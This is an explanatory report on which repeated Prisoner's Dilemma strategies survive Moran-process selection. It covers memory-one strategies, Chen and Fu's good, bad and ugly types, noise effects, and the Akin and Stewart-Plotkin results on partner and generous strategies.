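# Which repeated-game strategies survive selection among learned agents: good, bad and ugly types in the Prisoner's Dilemma

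## The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and selection in a finite population

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a two-player game in which each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both earn less when both defect than when both cooperate. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised it at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker later added the name and the story about prison sentences. Suppose that many agents play it with one another repeatedly, and that every so often a newcomer copies one of them and is more likely to choose a successful one. This report is about which ways of playing remain in the long run.

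Biologists ask which strategies survive selection among animals, where strategies are copied through reproduction, and social scientists ask the same about people, who imitate each other. The question also comes up in engineering. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that autonomous agents that respond only to individual rewards have little incentive to cooperate as a group. More recently, Chen and Fu (2023), in *Identifying Bridges and Catalysts for Persistent Cooperation Using Network-Based Approach*, sorted strategies into good, bad and ugly by how they treat a player who always cooperates, then calculated which types last under a selection model called the Moran process. Whether such results carry over to agents that learned their behaviour, or had a language model write it, depends on details of the game and the selection model.

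### The game and four ways to play it

Each player chooses to cooperate (C) or defect (D) without seeing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each earns the reward R. If both defect, each earns the punishment P. If only one defects, the defector earns the temptation T and the cooperator earns the sucker's payoff S. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when T > R > P > S. For repeated play, theorists usually also require 2R > T + S, so that two players cannot do better than steady cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other. Toupo, Rand and Strogatz (2015), in *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, used T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the values used by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, whose computer tournaments made the repeated game famous. With these values, each player averages 2.5 per round by taking turns and earns 3 per round by cooperating.

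In a single round, defecting earns a player more whatever the opponent does. Repetition weakens the case for defecting, because a player can base each move on what the opponent did earlier. The best-known strategy that does this is Tit for Tat (TFT), which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. In a ten-round match against TFT, a player who always defects (ALLD) earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14, while two TFT players who meet earn 30 each. A player who always cooperates (ALLC) never retaliates, so ALLD earns 50 against it over the same ten rounds. The argument for cooperating requires some uncertainty about when the match will end. If both players know which round is last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start.

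TFT needs to remember very little, and the same holds for a much larger family. A memory-one strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the previous round (own move first), plus some rule for the opening move. Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, write the standard examples like this:

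| Strategy | after CC | after CD | after DC | after DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ALLD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TFT | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Win-Stay, Lose-Shift (WSLS) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The entries can also be fractions. Two memory-one players then move at random among the four outcomes, and as long as they can't get stuck in any outcome, the share of rounds they spend in each one approaches a fixed value, which determines their average payoffs. The textbook chapter *Direct Reciprocity* works through an example in which the first player cooperates with probability 0.9 after the opponent cooperated and 0.3 after the opponent defected, while the second uses 0.7 and 0.1. In the long run, both cooperate in about 25% of rounds and both defect in another 25%. Only the first player cooperates in 32% of rounds, and only the second does in 19%. The first player averages 1.94 per round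 and the second 2.57, so the more forgiving player does worse.

WSLS repeats its last move after earning R or T and changes it after P or S. It differs from TFT most clearly when players can make mistakes. If one of two cooperating TFT players defects by accident, the other retaliates in the next round, the first retaliates for that, and they keep alternating until another accident. Two WSLS players recover from the same accident in two rounds. The victim earned S, so it switches to defection, while the accidental defector earned T, so it defects again. Both then earn P and switch back to cooperation. Nowak and Sigmund (1993), in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat*, called this rule Pavlov and reported its unexpected success in evolutionary simulations. Against ALLD, however, WSLS returns to cooperation every second round, so it averages 0.5 while ALLD averages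 3, as much as two cooperators earn from each other.

### One step of the Moran process

An agent's payoff depends on whom it meets, so payoffs in a single match do not determine which strategy spreads. The Moran process, which Patrick Moran proposed in 1958 as a model of gene frequencies, accounts for this in a population of fixed size N. In the version that Chen and Fu use, one step goes as follows.

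1. Each agent has an average payoff π from its matches with the others, and this gives it a fitness of exp(βπ).
2. The process picks one agent to reproduce, with probability proportional to fitness.
3. With probability 1 − μ the offspring has its parent's strategy. With the small probability μ it draws a strategy at random from the strategy pool, the fixed list of strategies available to newcomers.
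4. The offspring replaces another agent, picked at random regardless of fitness.

The number β is the selection strength. At β = 0 payoffs have no effect and the population changes by chance alone. At β = 0.1 an agent that earns one point more per round than another is about 1.1 times as likely to reproduce, and at β = 1 about 2.7 times. The exponential is a modelling choice that keeps fitness positive even when payoffs are negative, and makes the ratio of two agents' fitnesses depend only on the difference between their payoffs. Baek and colleagues instead let fitness rise linearly with payoff.

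Selection has only a small effect in a single step. Suppose that 60 of 100 agents play ALLC, 40 play ALLD, and β = 0.1. Each ALLC agent meets 59 cooperators and 40 defectors and averages 1.79, while each ALLD agent averages 3.42, nearly twice as much. The chance that the next parent is a defector is then 44%, compared with 40% if payoffs had no effect. The number of defectors rises by one with probability 0.27, falls by one with probability 0.23, and otherwise stays the same. This small bias in the random walk has a large effect only because it accumulates over many steps.

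If no new strategies arrive, the walk eventually ends with every agent playing the same strategy. The fixation probability ρ is the chance that a single newcomer's strategy takes over the whole population. If the newcomer's strategy earns exactly what everyone else's does, ρ is 1/N, because the whole population eventually descends from one of the present N agents, and each is equally likely to be that ancestor. Selection favors any strategy whose ρ is above 1/N.

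### Comparing two strategies

Let a be the payoff of strategy A against another A, b that of A against B, c that of B against A, and d that of B against B. Chen and Fu give the ratio between the two fixation probabilities as

ρ(A takes over B) / ρ(B takes over A) = exp{β[N(a + b − c − d)/2 − a + d]}

The bracket is the sum of A's payoff advantage over B at every mix of the two types. When the population contains k agents of type A, the odds that the next change adds an A rather than removes one are A's fitness divided by B's. With exponential fitness, this is exp(β × A's payoff advantage at that mix). To go from one A to a full population of them, the walk must pass through every mix from k = 1 to k = N − 1, and the ratio of the fixation probabilities is the product of these odds over all the mixes. Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, which gives the sum in the bracket.

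Averaged over all the mixes, an agent meets each type about half the time, so an A earns about (a + b)/2 and a B about (c + d)/2. Adding the difference over roughly N mixes gives N(a + b − c − d)/2. The remaining − a + d corrects for the fact that agents do not play against themselves, so an A can meet one fewer A than the population contains, and likewise for B. In a large population the correction hardly matters, and A is favored whenever a + b > c + d. Since N and β both multiply the payoff difference, a modest difference can produce a very large ratio.

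### When newcomers are rare

When the pool of strategies is large and new ones keep arriving, the population has too many possible mixtures to analyze. The standard simplification is to assume that μ is tiny. Each newcomer's strategy then either takes over or dies out before the next newcomer appears, so the population nearly always plays a single strategy and occasionally switches to another.

Fudenberg and Imhof (2006), in *Imitation Processes with Small Mutations*, proved that this shortcut is valid for a broad class of copying processes. As the mutation probability shrinks towards zero, the share of time with two strategies present shrinks in proportion to it, and the share with three or more shrinks faster. The full process therefore reduces to a table with one row and one column per strategy. The entry for a jump from "all play i" to "all play j" is the chance that a newcomer with strategy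 j appears, times the chance that it takes over. The table determines the stationary abundances, which are the shares of time the population spends on each strategy when jumps into each strategy balance jumps out of it.

With two strategies and equal arrival rates, the population divides its time between A and B in the ratio given by the formula above. With more strategies, the route matters, because a population that cannot move directly from i to j may still get there easily through a third strategy.

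The relative rates at which strategies mutate affect how much time the population spends on each, however rare mutations are. Fudenberg and Imhof give an example with three strategies and ten agents. When all mutations are equally likely, the population spends 72% of its time on the first strategy and 6% on the second. When players of the second strategy mutate a hundred times less often than the others, the shares become 10% and 87%, with the same payoffs. García and Traulsen (2012), in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, show that with two strategies and any finite selection strength, sufficiently unequal mutation rates can reverse any disadvantage in the game.

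The assumption that newcomers are rare is also quite demanding. In a population of 100, a strategy with no advantage that takes over needs about 10,000 steps to do so, and for the approximation to be good, the next newcomer should usually take longer than that to appear.

### ALLD, TFT, ALLC and back

Three strategies are enough to show the machinery at work. Toupo and colleagues give the long-run average payoffs of ALLD, TFT and ALLC, which ignore the opening round. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 they are:

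| Average payoff of | against ALLD | against TFT | against ALLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLD | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| TFT | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| ALLC | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Chen and Fu use N = 100 and β = 0.1. For TFT as A and ALLD as B, a = 3 and b = c = d = 1. The bracket is 100 × 2/2 − 3 + 1 = 98, so the exponent is 9.8. Since exp(9.8) is about 18,000, TFT is about 18,000 times as likely to replace ALLD as ALLD is to replace TFT. For ALLC and TFT, all four payoffs are 3, so the exponent is zero and each replaces the other with probability 1/100. For ALLC as A and ALLD as B, a = 3, b = 0, c = 5 and d = 1, so the exponent is 0.1 × (−150 − 2) = −15.2. ALLC is only about 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ times as likely to replace ALLD as ALLD is to replace ALLC.

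The population therefore tends to move in a cycle. It goes from ALLD to TFT because TFT players do well with each other and lose nothing to defectors. It then drifts from TFT to ALLC because the two strategies behave identically as long as everyone cooperates. ALLC has no defence against defectors, so the population returns to ALLD.

The ratios don't determine how long each stage lasts. That depends on the fixation probabilities themselves, which follow from the same payoff gaps. A single TFT player takes over an ALLD population with probability 0.035, a single ALLC player takes over a TFT population with probability 0.01, and a single ALLD player takes over an ALLC population with probability 0.18. On average, it therefore takes about 29 TFT newcomers before one takes over a uniform ALLD population, about 100 ALLC newcomers for a TFT population, and only five or six ALLD newcomers for an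 ALLC population. If all three strategies arrive equally often, the population spends about 75% of its time at TFT, 21% at ALLD and 4% at ALLC in the long run.

Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, found this cycle in finite populations, and found that the time average can lie entirely on TFT. This was surprising because ALLD is the only strict Nash equilibrium among the three, meaning that any deviation against it does strictly worse. Their model also subtracts a small complexity cost from TFT's payoff, since TFT has to keep track of the opponent. With this cost, selection favors the move from TFT to ALLC, which would otherwise happen by drift. If the cost is 0.1 per round in the example above, ALLC replaces TFT about 2.7 times as readily as TFT replaces ALLC.

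The result depends on chance. Toupo and colleagues studied the same three strategies in an infinitely large population, where each strategy's share grows or shrinks smoothly according to its payoff. With no complexity cost and no mutation, nearly every starting mixture ends up as a mix of TFT and ALLC. With any positive cost and still no mutation, ALLD takes over permanently. A finite population can escape from ALLD because a few TFT players sometimes multiply by luck until there are enough of them to profit from meeting each other.

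The long-run averages leave out the opening round, which affects how much luck TFT players need to take over. In matches of exactly ten rounds, TFT averages 0.9 against ALLD, and ALLD averages 1.4 against TFT. TFT players then earn less than the defectors around them until there are eight TFT players in the population. The chance that a single TFT newcomer takes over the population drops from 3.5% to 2.6%, still well above the neutral 1%, and the ratio in TFT's favour falls from 18,000 to about 1,500. Including the opening round does not change the direction of the cycle.

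TFT no longer dominates when players make mistakes. In *Tit-for-Tat or Win-Stay, Lose-Shift?*, Imhof, Nowak and Fudenberg name two weaknesses of TFT: it cannot correct erroneous moves, and ALLC can undermine it by drift. Noise makes the second weakness worse. If each intended move has even a very small chance of flipping, two TFT players spend equal time in all four outcomes over a long match and average 2.25 instead of 3, while ALLC is hardly affected. In the worked example, ALLC and TFT were neutral without noise, but with noise ALLC replaces TFT about 39 times as readily as TFT replaces ALLC. The stationary abundances shift to about 62% ALLD, 29% TFT and 9% ALLC. Baek and colleagues got a very similar figure for ALLD from a somewhat different set-up, with linear fitness, other payoffs and a fourth strategy that does the opposite of TFT. Their population went round the same cycle but spent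 61.9% of its time at ALLD.

Even the noise-free result makes selection look slightly more favourable to cooperation than it is. García and Traulsen (2025) argue in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* that a pool of ALLC, TFT and ALLD is biased towards cooperation, because two of its three strategies cooperate with their own kind. Without selection, the population would spend a third of its time at each strategy and so cooperate 67% of the time. Selection in the worked example raises that to 79%. With rare mistakes, TFT players cooperate with each other only half the time, so the baseline is 50%, and selection lowers cooperation to about 24%.

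## How strategies are sorted into good, bad and ugly

The cycle between ALLD, TFT and ALLC involves only three strategies, but game theorists have published hundreds. Chen and Fu examined 110 of them and, to capture how they compete, grouped them by what ALLC earns against them on average in the long run. A strategy is good if ALLC earns R, bad if ALLC earns S, and ugly if ALLC earns something in between. Grouping by memory does not help much, since ALLC and ALLD both ignore the past, yet ALLC always cooperates and ALLD always defects.

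ALLC is a natural test opponent because it never defects, even in retaliation. Any defection against it is unprovoked, and a selfish player has no reason not to defect. Earlier classifications compared a player's payoff with the opponent's, which measures fairness. Chen and Fu wanted to measure how cooperative a strategy is in itself. When they tested 25 strategies in the Moran process, the good ones were collectively more abundant than the bad or the ugly ones.

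### Working out the type of a memory-one strategy

Against ALLC only two outcomes are possible: CC and DC, with the strategy's own move first. So only two of a memory-one strategy's four probabilities matter, namely p_CC, its chance of cooperating after CC, and p_DC, its chance of cooperating after DC. Let q be the share of rounds in which it cooperates in the long run. It can cooperate in a given round either by continuing to cooperate or by returning from defection, so

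q = q × p_CC + (1 − q) × p_DC, which gives q = p_DC / (1 − p_CC + p_DC)

If a strategy cooperates with ALLC in a fraction q of rounds, ALLC earns qR + (1 − q)S, which is 3q with the usual payoffs, and the strategy earns 5 − 2q. q depends on how often the strategy defects after mutual cooperation (1 − p_CC) compared with how often it returns to cooperation after defecting against a cooperator (p_DC).

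| Strategy | p_CC | p_DC | q | ALLC earns | Strategy earns | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | good |
| Extortionate strategy (8/9, 1/2, 1/3, 0) | 8/9 | 1/3 | 0.75 | 2.25 | 3.5 | ugly |
| Win-Shift, Lose-Stay | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 4 | ugly |
| ALLD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | bad |

Win-Shift, Lose-Stay reverses every move of WSLS, so against ALLC it alternates between cooperation and defection. An extortionate strategy fixes its own surplus over P at a multiple of its opponent's surplus. The one in the table comes from a general formula in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* (Murase and Baek, 2020), with the multiple set to two. Against ALLC, it earns 2.5 more than P, while ALLC earns 1.25 more. For a multiple of χ, q = (4 + χ)/(2 + 3χ), which falls from 1 towards 1/3 as χ grows. Every extortioner is therefore ugly, and even the harshest leaves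 ALLC with slightly more than 1 per round, whereas ALLD leaves it with nothing.

WSLS always cooperates after CC and never after DC, so the formula gives q = 0/0 and does not determine its type. If WSLS opens with cooperation against ALLC, both players earn 3 and it keeps cooperating, so it is good. But if it defects even once, it earns 5 and keeps defecting forever, so a WSLS player that opens with defection is bad. Akin (2013), in *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, explains that two strategies can have more than one set of outcomes that they never leave once they are in it, and the opening moves then affect the long-run payoffs. If WSLS chose its opening move by flipping a coin, ALLC would earn 3 in half of the matches and 0 in the other half, for an expected payoff of 1.5. WSLS would then count as ugly, even though it would not count as ugly in any single match.

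Sixteen memory-one strategies use only the probabilities 0 and 1. The formula classifies four of them as good, four as bad and four as ugly with q = 0.5. The remaining four are undecided, like WSLS. One of these is Grim, which cooperates until the first defection and then always defects.

### What the type implies for competition with ALLC

In a large population, selection favours strategy A over strategy B when a + b > c + d, as the previous section showed. When B is ALLC, this becomes a + (5 − 2q) > 3q + 3, which simplifies to a > 5q − 2, where a is what A earns against a copy of itself.

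Selection favours a good strategy over ALLC only if the strategy averages more than 3 against a copy of itself. No strategy does, so a good strategy is at best neutral with ALLC, as TFT is. For a bad strategy the threshold is −2, which every strategy exceeds, so selection always favours a bad strategy over ALLC. With N = 100 and β = 0.1, any bad strategy is at least about four million times as likely to replace ALLC as ALLC is to replace it.

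Knowing that a strategy is ugly tells us little about whether it can spread among unconditional cooperators (ALLC). Two extortioners end up defecting against each other and earn 1, which is below their threshold of 1.75, and ALLC is about 35 times as likely to replace the extortioner in the table as to be replaced by it. Two Win-Shift, Lose-Stay players also end up defecting against each other and earn 1, but this is above their threshold of 0.5, so their strategy is about 15 times as likely to replace ALLC as to be replaced by it.

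### Nice strategies, partners and rivals

Game theorists already had other terms for types of strategies, and these overlap confusingly with good, bad and ugly. Hilbe, Traulsen and Sigmund (2015), in *Partners or rivals?*, define a nice strategy as one that is never the first to defect and a cautious strategy as one that is never the first to cooperate. A partner is a nice strategy which ensures that if it earns less than R, its opponent does too. A rival never earns less than its opponent. Hilbe and colleagues call rivals "competitive", and other authors call them "unbeatable" or "defensible".

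The table applies these definitions to long-run average payoffs in a game without mistakes.

| Strategy | Type | Payoff against a copy | Nice or cautious | Partner | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | good | 3 | nice | no | no |
| TFT | good | 3 | nice | yes | yes |
| TFT, opening with defection | good | 1 | cautious | no | yes |
| WSLS | good | 3 | nice | no | no |
| WSLS, opening with defection | bad | 3 | neither | no | no |
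| Extortionate strategy, opening with defection | ugly | 1 | cautious | no | yes |
| ALLD | bad | 1 | cautious | no | yes |

Every nice strategy is good, because ALLC never gives it an occasion to defect, but some good strategies are not nice. The version of TFT that opens with defection exploits ALLC only in the first round, which does not affect the long-run average, so it is good. Yet two of these players never cooperate with each other. A WSLS player that opens with defection exploits ALLC for ever, but when two of them meet, both earn P in the first round, switch, and cooperate from then on. The share of time that a population spends at good strategies therefore does not measure how much its members cooperate.

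Being good differs from being nice only because long-run average payoffs don't depend on the opening rounds. If every round has some chance of being the last, the first round affects the payoff, and ALLC earns exactly R only against a strategy that cooperates with it in every round, so good and nice mean the same thing.

A good strategy need not be a partner either. ALLC is an example, since ALLD earns 5 against it. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, Akin's conditions for a partner reduce to p_CC = 1, p_CD + (2/3)p_DC < 1 and p_CD + p_DD < 1. WSLS fails only the last condition, and only narrowly, because its sum is exactly 1. ALLD can exploit it every second round and still average R.

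Hilbe and colleagues show that two test opponents are enough to check whether a nice memory-one strategy is a partner. One is ALLD. The other defects in the first round and afterwards defects only when both players have just cooperated. A generous version of TFT that forgives 40% of defections is not a partner, because the second opponent earns 3.08 against it and leaves it with 2.31. To be a partner, it would have to forgive less than a third of defections. Testing it against ALLD alone would not show this, since ALLD earns only 2.6. Neither would a match against ALLC, because TFT is good however often it forgives.

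Rivals can be good (TFT), ugly (the extortionate strategy) or bad (ALLD). Sources disagree about whether extortioners are cautious. Chen and Fu give them as an example of strategies that are neither nice nor cautious, but Hilbe and colleagues prove that every rival, and so every extortioner, must be cautious when later rounds count for less than earlier ones. If all rounds count equally, the opening move doesn't affect the average payoff, so an extortioner can cooperate first and still be a rival.

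TFT is also both a partner and a rival only when players make no mistakes. Murase and Baek explain that a partner has to forgive an accidental defection and a rival has to punish a deliberate one, but a player cannot tell them apart. With rare errors, they found that no deterministic memory-one strategy is both, and that only eight of the 65,536 deterministic strategies that use the last two rounds are.

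The word "good" has different meanings in this literature. Akin uses it for what is here called a partner, a usage that Hilbe and colleagues found "too general". ALLC is good in Chen and Fu's sense but not in Akin's, so a theorem about Akin's good strategies does not cover every strategy that Chen and Fu call good.

### The effect of randomness and noise

Apart from the undecided cases, a memory-one strategy is good only if p_CC is exactly 1 and bad only if p_DC is exactly 0. Any policy that randomizes after both CC and DC is ugly. A neural network that outputs probabilities usually gives every move some chance, so nearly all such agents would be ugly, whatever they had learned.

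The ugly label then covers very different behaviour. An agent with p_CC = 0.99 and p_DC = 0.9 has q ≈ 0.989, and ALLC earns 2.97 against it, nearly the full reward. If p_DC is 0.01 instead, q drops to 0.5 and ALLC earns 1.5. Both agents defect after mutual cooperation 1% of the time, but the first usually returns to cooperation in the next round, while the second keeps defecting for 100 rounds on average. ALLC earns just 0.03 against a third ugly agent, whose p_CC and p_DC are both 0.01.

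Noise has the same effect on strategies that contain no randomness of their own. If each intended move flips with probability ε, an intended cooperation probability p becomes (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p), which always lies between ε and 1 − ε (Hutter, 2023, *Balancing Cooperativeness and Adaptiveness in the (Noisy) Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*). ALLC's moves flip too, so it occasionally defects, and its opponent's responses to defection begin to matter. With 1% noise, the most that ALLC can earn is 2.99, from another ALLC player, and the least is 0.04, from ALLD. Since no strategy can give ALLC exactly 3 or exactly 0, every strategy is ugly. Chen and Fu assume a game without errors and leave noise to later work.

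Noise resolves the ambiguity about WSLS. Yi, Baek and Choi (2016), in *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat*, point out that errors let players escape from any repeating pattern, so the long-run average no longer depends on the opening moves. In a match between WSLS and ALLC, a slip by either player switches WSLS from cooperating to exploiting, or back. WSLS therefore spends half its time doing each, and ALLC averages about 1.5 when noise is low. At a noise level of 1%, each phase lasts about 50 rounds, so in a 20-round match WSLS would usually look either good or bad, depending on its opening.

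Strategies that are indistinguishable without mistakes can produce very different payoffs when mistakes occur. *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* reports total payoffs for a version of the game in which players take turns and sometimes make errors. ALLC earns 190.0 against itself and −80.0 against ALLD. Against three strategies that would cooperate fully with it if nobody made mistakes, ALLC earns 176.6 (TFT), 67.3 (WSLS) and −28.8 (Grim).

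### Tolerance bands for learned agents

The types need some tolerance to be useful for learned agents. The bands below are this report's own proposal and do not come from Chen and Fu. An agent's score is the payoff ALLC earns against it, rescaled so that 0 is what ALLC earns against ALLD and 1 is what it earns against another ALLC player at the same noise level. An agent is approximately good if it scores 0.95 or above, approximately bad if it scores 0.05 or below, and ugly in between. Without noise, the score equals q, and the two limits correspond to ALLC payoffs of 2.85 and 0.15.

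These bands work only when noise is fairly low. TFT scores 0.99 at 1% noise but exactly 0.95 at 5% noise, because it retaliates against ALLC's accidental defections. Above 5% noise it would count as ugly, although it still never starts a conflict on purpose.

The matches also have to be long enough. If the agent with p_CC = 0.99 and p_DC = 0.01 opens with cooperation, it would cooperate with ALLC in every round of 61% of 50-round matches, although in the long run it defects half the time. A simple safeguard is to run a second match, change one of the agent's early moves to defection, and check whether it returns to cooperation. TFT returns in the next round, whereas WSLS keeps defecting.

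A limit of 0.95 is a matter of convenience, but selection can act on much smaller differences. An agent that defects at random in 1% of rounds is approximately good, yet it has a slight advantage over ALLC. With N = 100 and β = 0.1, it is only 1.2 times as likely to replace ALLC as ALLC is to replace it. With N = 1,000 and β = 1, the ratio is over 400 million. The bands describe how an agent behaves, and two agents in the same band may have very different chances of survival in a large population under strong selection.

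### What the ALLC test misses

The formula for q uses only p_CC and p_DC, so the test does not measure how a strategy responds to defection. ALLC and TFT are both classed as good, even though ALLD can exploit ALLC in every round and TFT in at most one.

Yi and colleagues require any successful strategy to exploit ALLC, meaning that it earns more than ALLC when the two meet, to prevent the drift towards ALLC that lets defectors in. For a memory-one strategy without noise, this means 5 − 2q > 3q, or q < 1, which rules out exactly the good strategies. The strategy they propose normally plays TFT, but after defecting by mistake it does the opposite of the opponent's last move. Two copies of it return to cooperation within a few rounds. After such a mistake against ALLC, it keeps defecting because ALLC keeps cooperating.

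Hutter also lists cooperation with ALLC among TFT's weaknesses, because TFT could earn more by defecting, and cites an earlier proposal by Neill that a strategy should be "C-exploiting". Hutter's strategy starts with a forgiving form of TFT, builds a model of the opponent from its responses, and switches to a more profitable reply if it finds one. It returns to the forgiving form if the switch lowers its payoff or if the opponent starts earning more than R. The strategy cooperates with its own copies, and the best reply to it is to cooperate, but Hutter designed it to defect against any opponent that cooperates unconditionally. Against a pool of 239 strategies, it outperformed the best earlier strategies at every noise level tested, from 0 to 10%. An agent like this would treat retaliators well and ALLC badly, so a test against ALLC alone would not show how well it treats retaliators.

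The test also gives little information about how copies of a strategy treat each other. *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* gives the cooperation rates between copies of all sixteen deterministic memory-one strategies when errors are rare. The four good ones cooperate with their copies in 50% to 100% of rounds and the four bad ones in 0% to 50%. TFT, which is good, and its exact opposite, which is bad, both cooperate with their copies in 50% of rounds. With longer memories, the test can be even less informative, because a strategy can use its first moves as a handshake and cooperate only with players that return it. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms*, found that some trained strategies evolved such handshakes.

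A fuller test would therefore add matches against ALLD, TFT and a copy of the agent. The match against a copy matters most for how much the population cooperates, because when newcomers are rare, nearly all matches are between copies and ALLC may hardly ever be present.

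## The case that fully cooperative strategies prevail

If all the agents in a population play the same strategy, they can average at most R per round, and only by cooperating almost all the time. Some theorists argue that selection tends to bring populations to this point. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, concluded that "it is generosity, not extortion, that rules". Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, described evolutionary processes with "the astonishing ability of driving direct reciprocity to maximum payoff". Their case builds on a theorem about two players.

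### Akin's theorem

Akin proved that a memory-one strategy with p_CC = 1 that opens with cooperation is a partner, one that no opponent can push below R without earning less than R itself, exactly when

(T − R)/(R − S) × p_DC < 1 − p_CD

(T − R)/(R − P) × p_DD < 1 − p_CD

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the two fractions are 2/3 and 1.

The proof starts by counting switches. Over a long match, a player switches from cooperation to defection as often as it switches back, give or take one. A player with p_CC = 1 stops cooperating only after CD (it cooperated and the opponent defected), and it can resume only after DC or DD. If v_CD, v_DC and v_DD are the shares of rounds with these outcomes, then

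(1 − p_CD) v_CD = p_DC v_DC + p_DD v_DD

This holds against any opponent, however long its memory.

The second step compares the opponent's payoff with R. With the usual payoffs, the opponent earns 2 more than R in each CD round, 3 less in each DC round and 2 less in each DD round. Its average therefore differs from R by 2v_CD − 3v_DC − 2v_DD. Replacing v_CD with the help of the first equation turns this into

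[2p_DC/(1 − p_CD) − 3] v_DC + [2p_DD/(1 − p_CD) − 2] v_DD

Akin's inequalities hold exactly when both brackets are negative. The opponent can then reach R only if v_DC and v_DD are zero, in which case v_CD is zero too and both players earn R. To exploit a partner repeatedly, an opponent has to get it to cooperate again after each defection, and it loses more payoff doing so than it gains from the exploitation.

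| Strategy | p_CD + (2/3)p_DC | p_CD + p_DD | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | 2/3 | 0 | partner |
| Generous TFT, forgiving 1/4 of defections | 11/12 | 1/2 | partner |
| Generous TFT, forgiving 1/3 of defections | 1 | 2/3 | on the boundary |
| WSLS | 0 | 1 | on the boundary |
| ALLC | 5/3 | 2 | fails both conditions |

Both sums have to be below 1. The usual version of Generous TFT forgives as many defections as it can without letting any opponent earn more than R. With these payoffs it forgives one third of them, which puts it on the boundary. No opponent can earn more than R against a boundary strategy, but some can earn exactly R while the strategy earns less, as ALLD does against WSLS. WSLS is on the boundary only because T − R equals R − P here. If the temptation T were 4.9 instead of 5, WSLS would be a partner.

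Akin (2015), in *What You Gotta Know to Play Good in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, argues that partner strategies solve the dilemma in the sense that an opponent who knows a player is using one can do no better than cooperate. The player can announce the strategy, or the opponent (Y) can estimate the player's probabilities of cooperating from the early rounds, and "once it is recognized, Y's best response is to cooperate".

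Although TFT is a partner, the same article recommends against it because two TFT players can get stuck in mutual defection. The article instead suggests (1, ε, 1 − ε, ε) with a small positive ε, which is a partner at the usual payoffs for any ε below 1/2. The payoffs in the two inequalities are the opponent's, so in practice a player has to estimate how much the opponent values each outcome before it knows how forgiving it can be.

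### Generous strategies in a finite population

The theorem concerns a player that maximizes its own payoff, but success in a population depends on earning more than the others. A newcomer that earns less than R against the residents can still spread if it lowers their payoffs even more. Being a partner is therefore not quite enough to resist invasion, and Stewart and Plotkin worked out what else is needed.

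A strategy is generous if it agrees to mutual cooperation and loses more than its opponent whenever play departs from mutual cooperation. In the simplest generous strategies, the opponent's shortfall from R is a fixed fraction f of the generous player's. With the usual payoffs, (1, 1/13, 1, 2/13) has f = 2/3. ALLD earns 1.57 against it, which is 1.43 below R, and leaves it with 0.86, which is 2.14 below R. TFT is the limiting case f = 1, in which both players lose equally. In the limiting case f = 0, which with these payoffs is (1, 1/3, 1, 2/3), the opponent loses nothing.

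Stewart and Plotkin call a resident strategy robust if no newcomer's strategy has a fixation probability above 1/N. They proved that, when selection is weak, a generous strategy with a fixed ratio is robust if

f ≥ (N + 1)/(2N − 1)

The two terms reflect how often each side meets the other while the newcomer is spreading. Newcomers mostly meet residents at first, so the newcomer's loss has weight 2N − 1 and the residents' loss has weight N + 1. The newcomer must therefore lose at least 0.58 times as much as the residents do for N = 10, 0.51 times as much for N = 100, and about half as much in very large populations. The newcomer's memory makes no difference, because no strategy can earn more than R against its own copies.

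Robustness limits forgiveness much more tightly than Akin's theorem does. In the donation game Stewart and Plotkin used, cooperating costs the player C = 1 and gives the opponent B = 3. Generous TFT is a partner in this game if it forgives less than 67% of defections, but it is robust in a population of 100 only if it forgives at most 28%. WSLS is also a partner, but it is not generous, and Stewart and Plotkin found a strategy that selection favours as a replacement for it.

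Partners do well when they are common because they earn R from nearly everyone they meet, while a deviator earns less than R from nearly everyone. If one ALLD player enters a population of 99 generous players using (1, 1/13, 1, 2/13), the ALLD player averages 1.57 and each of the others averages 2.98. With β = 0.1, the ALLD player's chance of taking over is about 1 in 23,000, compared with 1 in 100 for a neutral newcomer. A single generous player takes over an ALLD population with probability 2.2%. ALLD earns more than the generous player in every match between them, but the generous players make up for it in their matches with each other.

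Some strategies fix a linear relation between the two players' payoffs. Stewart and Plotkin also proved that if such a strategy does not agree to mutual cooperation, some generous strategy can selectively replace it in any population of more than two. This includes the extortionate strategies. They simulated 1,000 populations of 100 players that started with extortionate strategies and could adopt only these linear strategies. On average, the populations moved all the way to generosity.

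Their main simulation allowed all memory-one strategies. Newcomers were rare, and their four probabilities were random numbers between 0 and 1. Each run continued until newcomers had taken over the population ten million times. Except in very small populations, the residents spent more than 100 times as long close to the robust generous strategies as they would have without selection. Strategies near WSLS also did well. Further simulations used a few well-known strategies and populations of 2 to 1,000. In these, WSLS and generous strategies dominated once the population was large enough, and which did best depended on population size, mutation rate and the strategies available.

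The hundredfold figure is relative to the share of time expected by chance, so the region of robust generous strategies must cover less than 1% of the strategy space. The result shows that selection strongly favours these strategies over an average strategy, but populations may still spend much of their time elsewhere.

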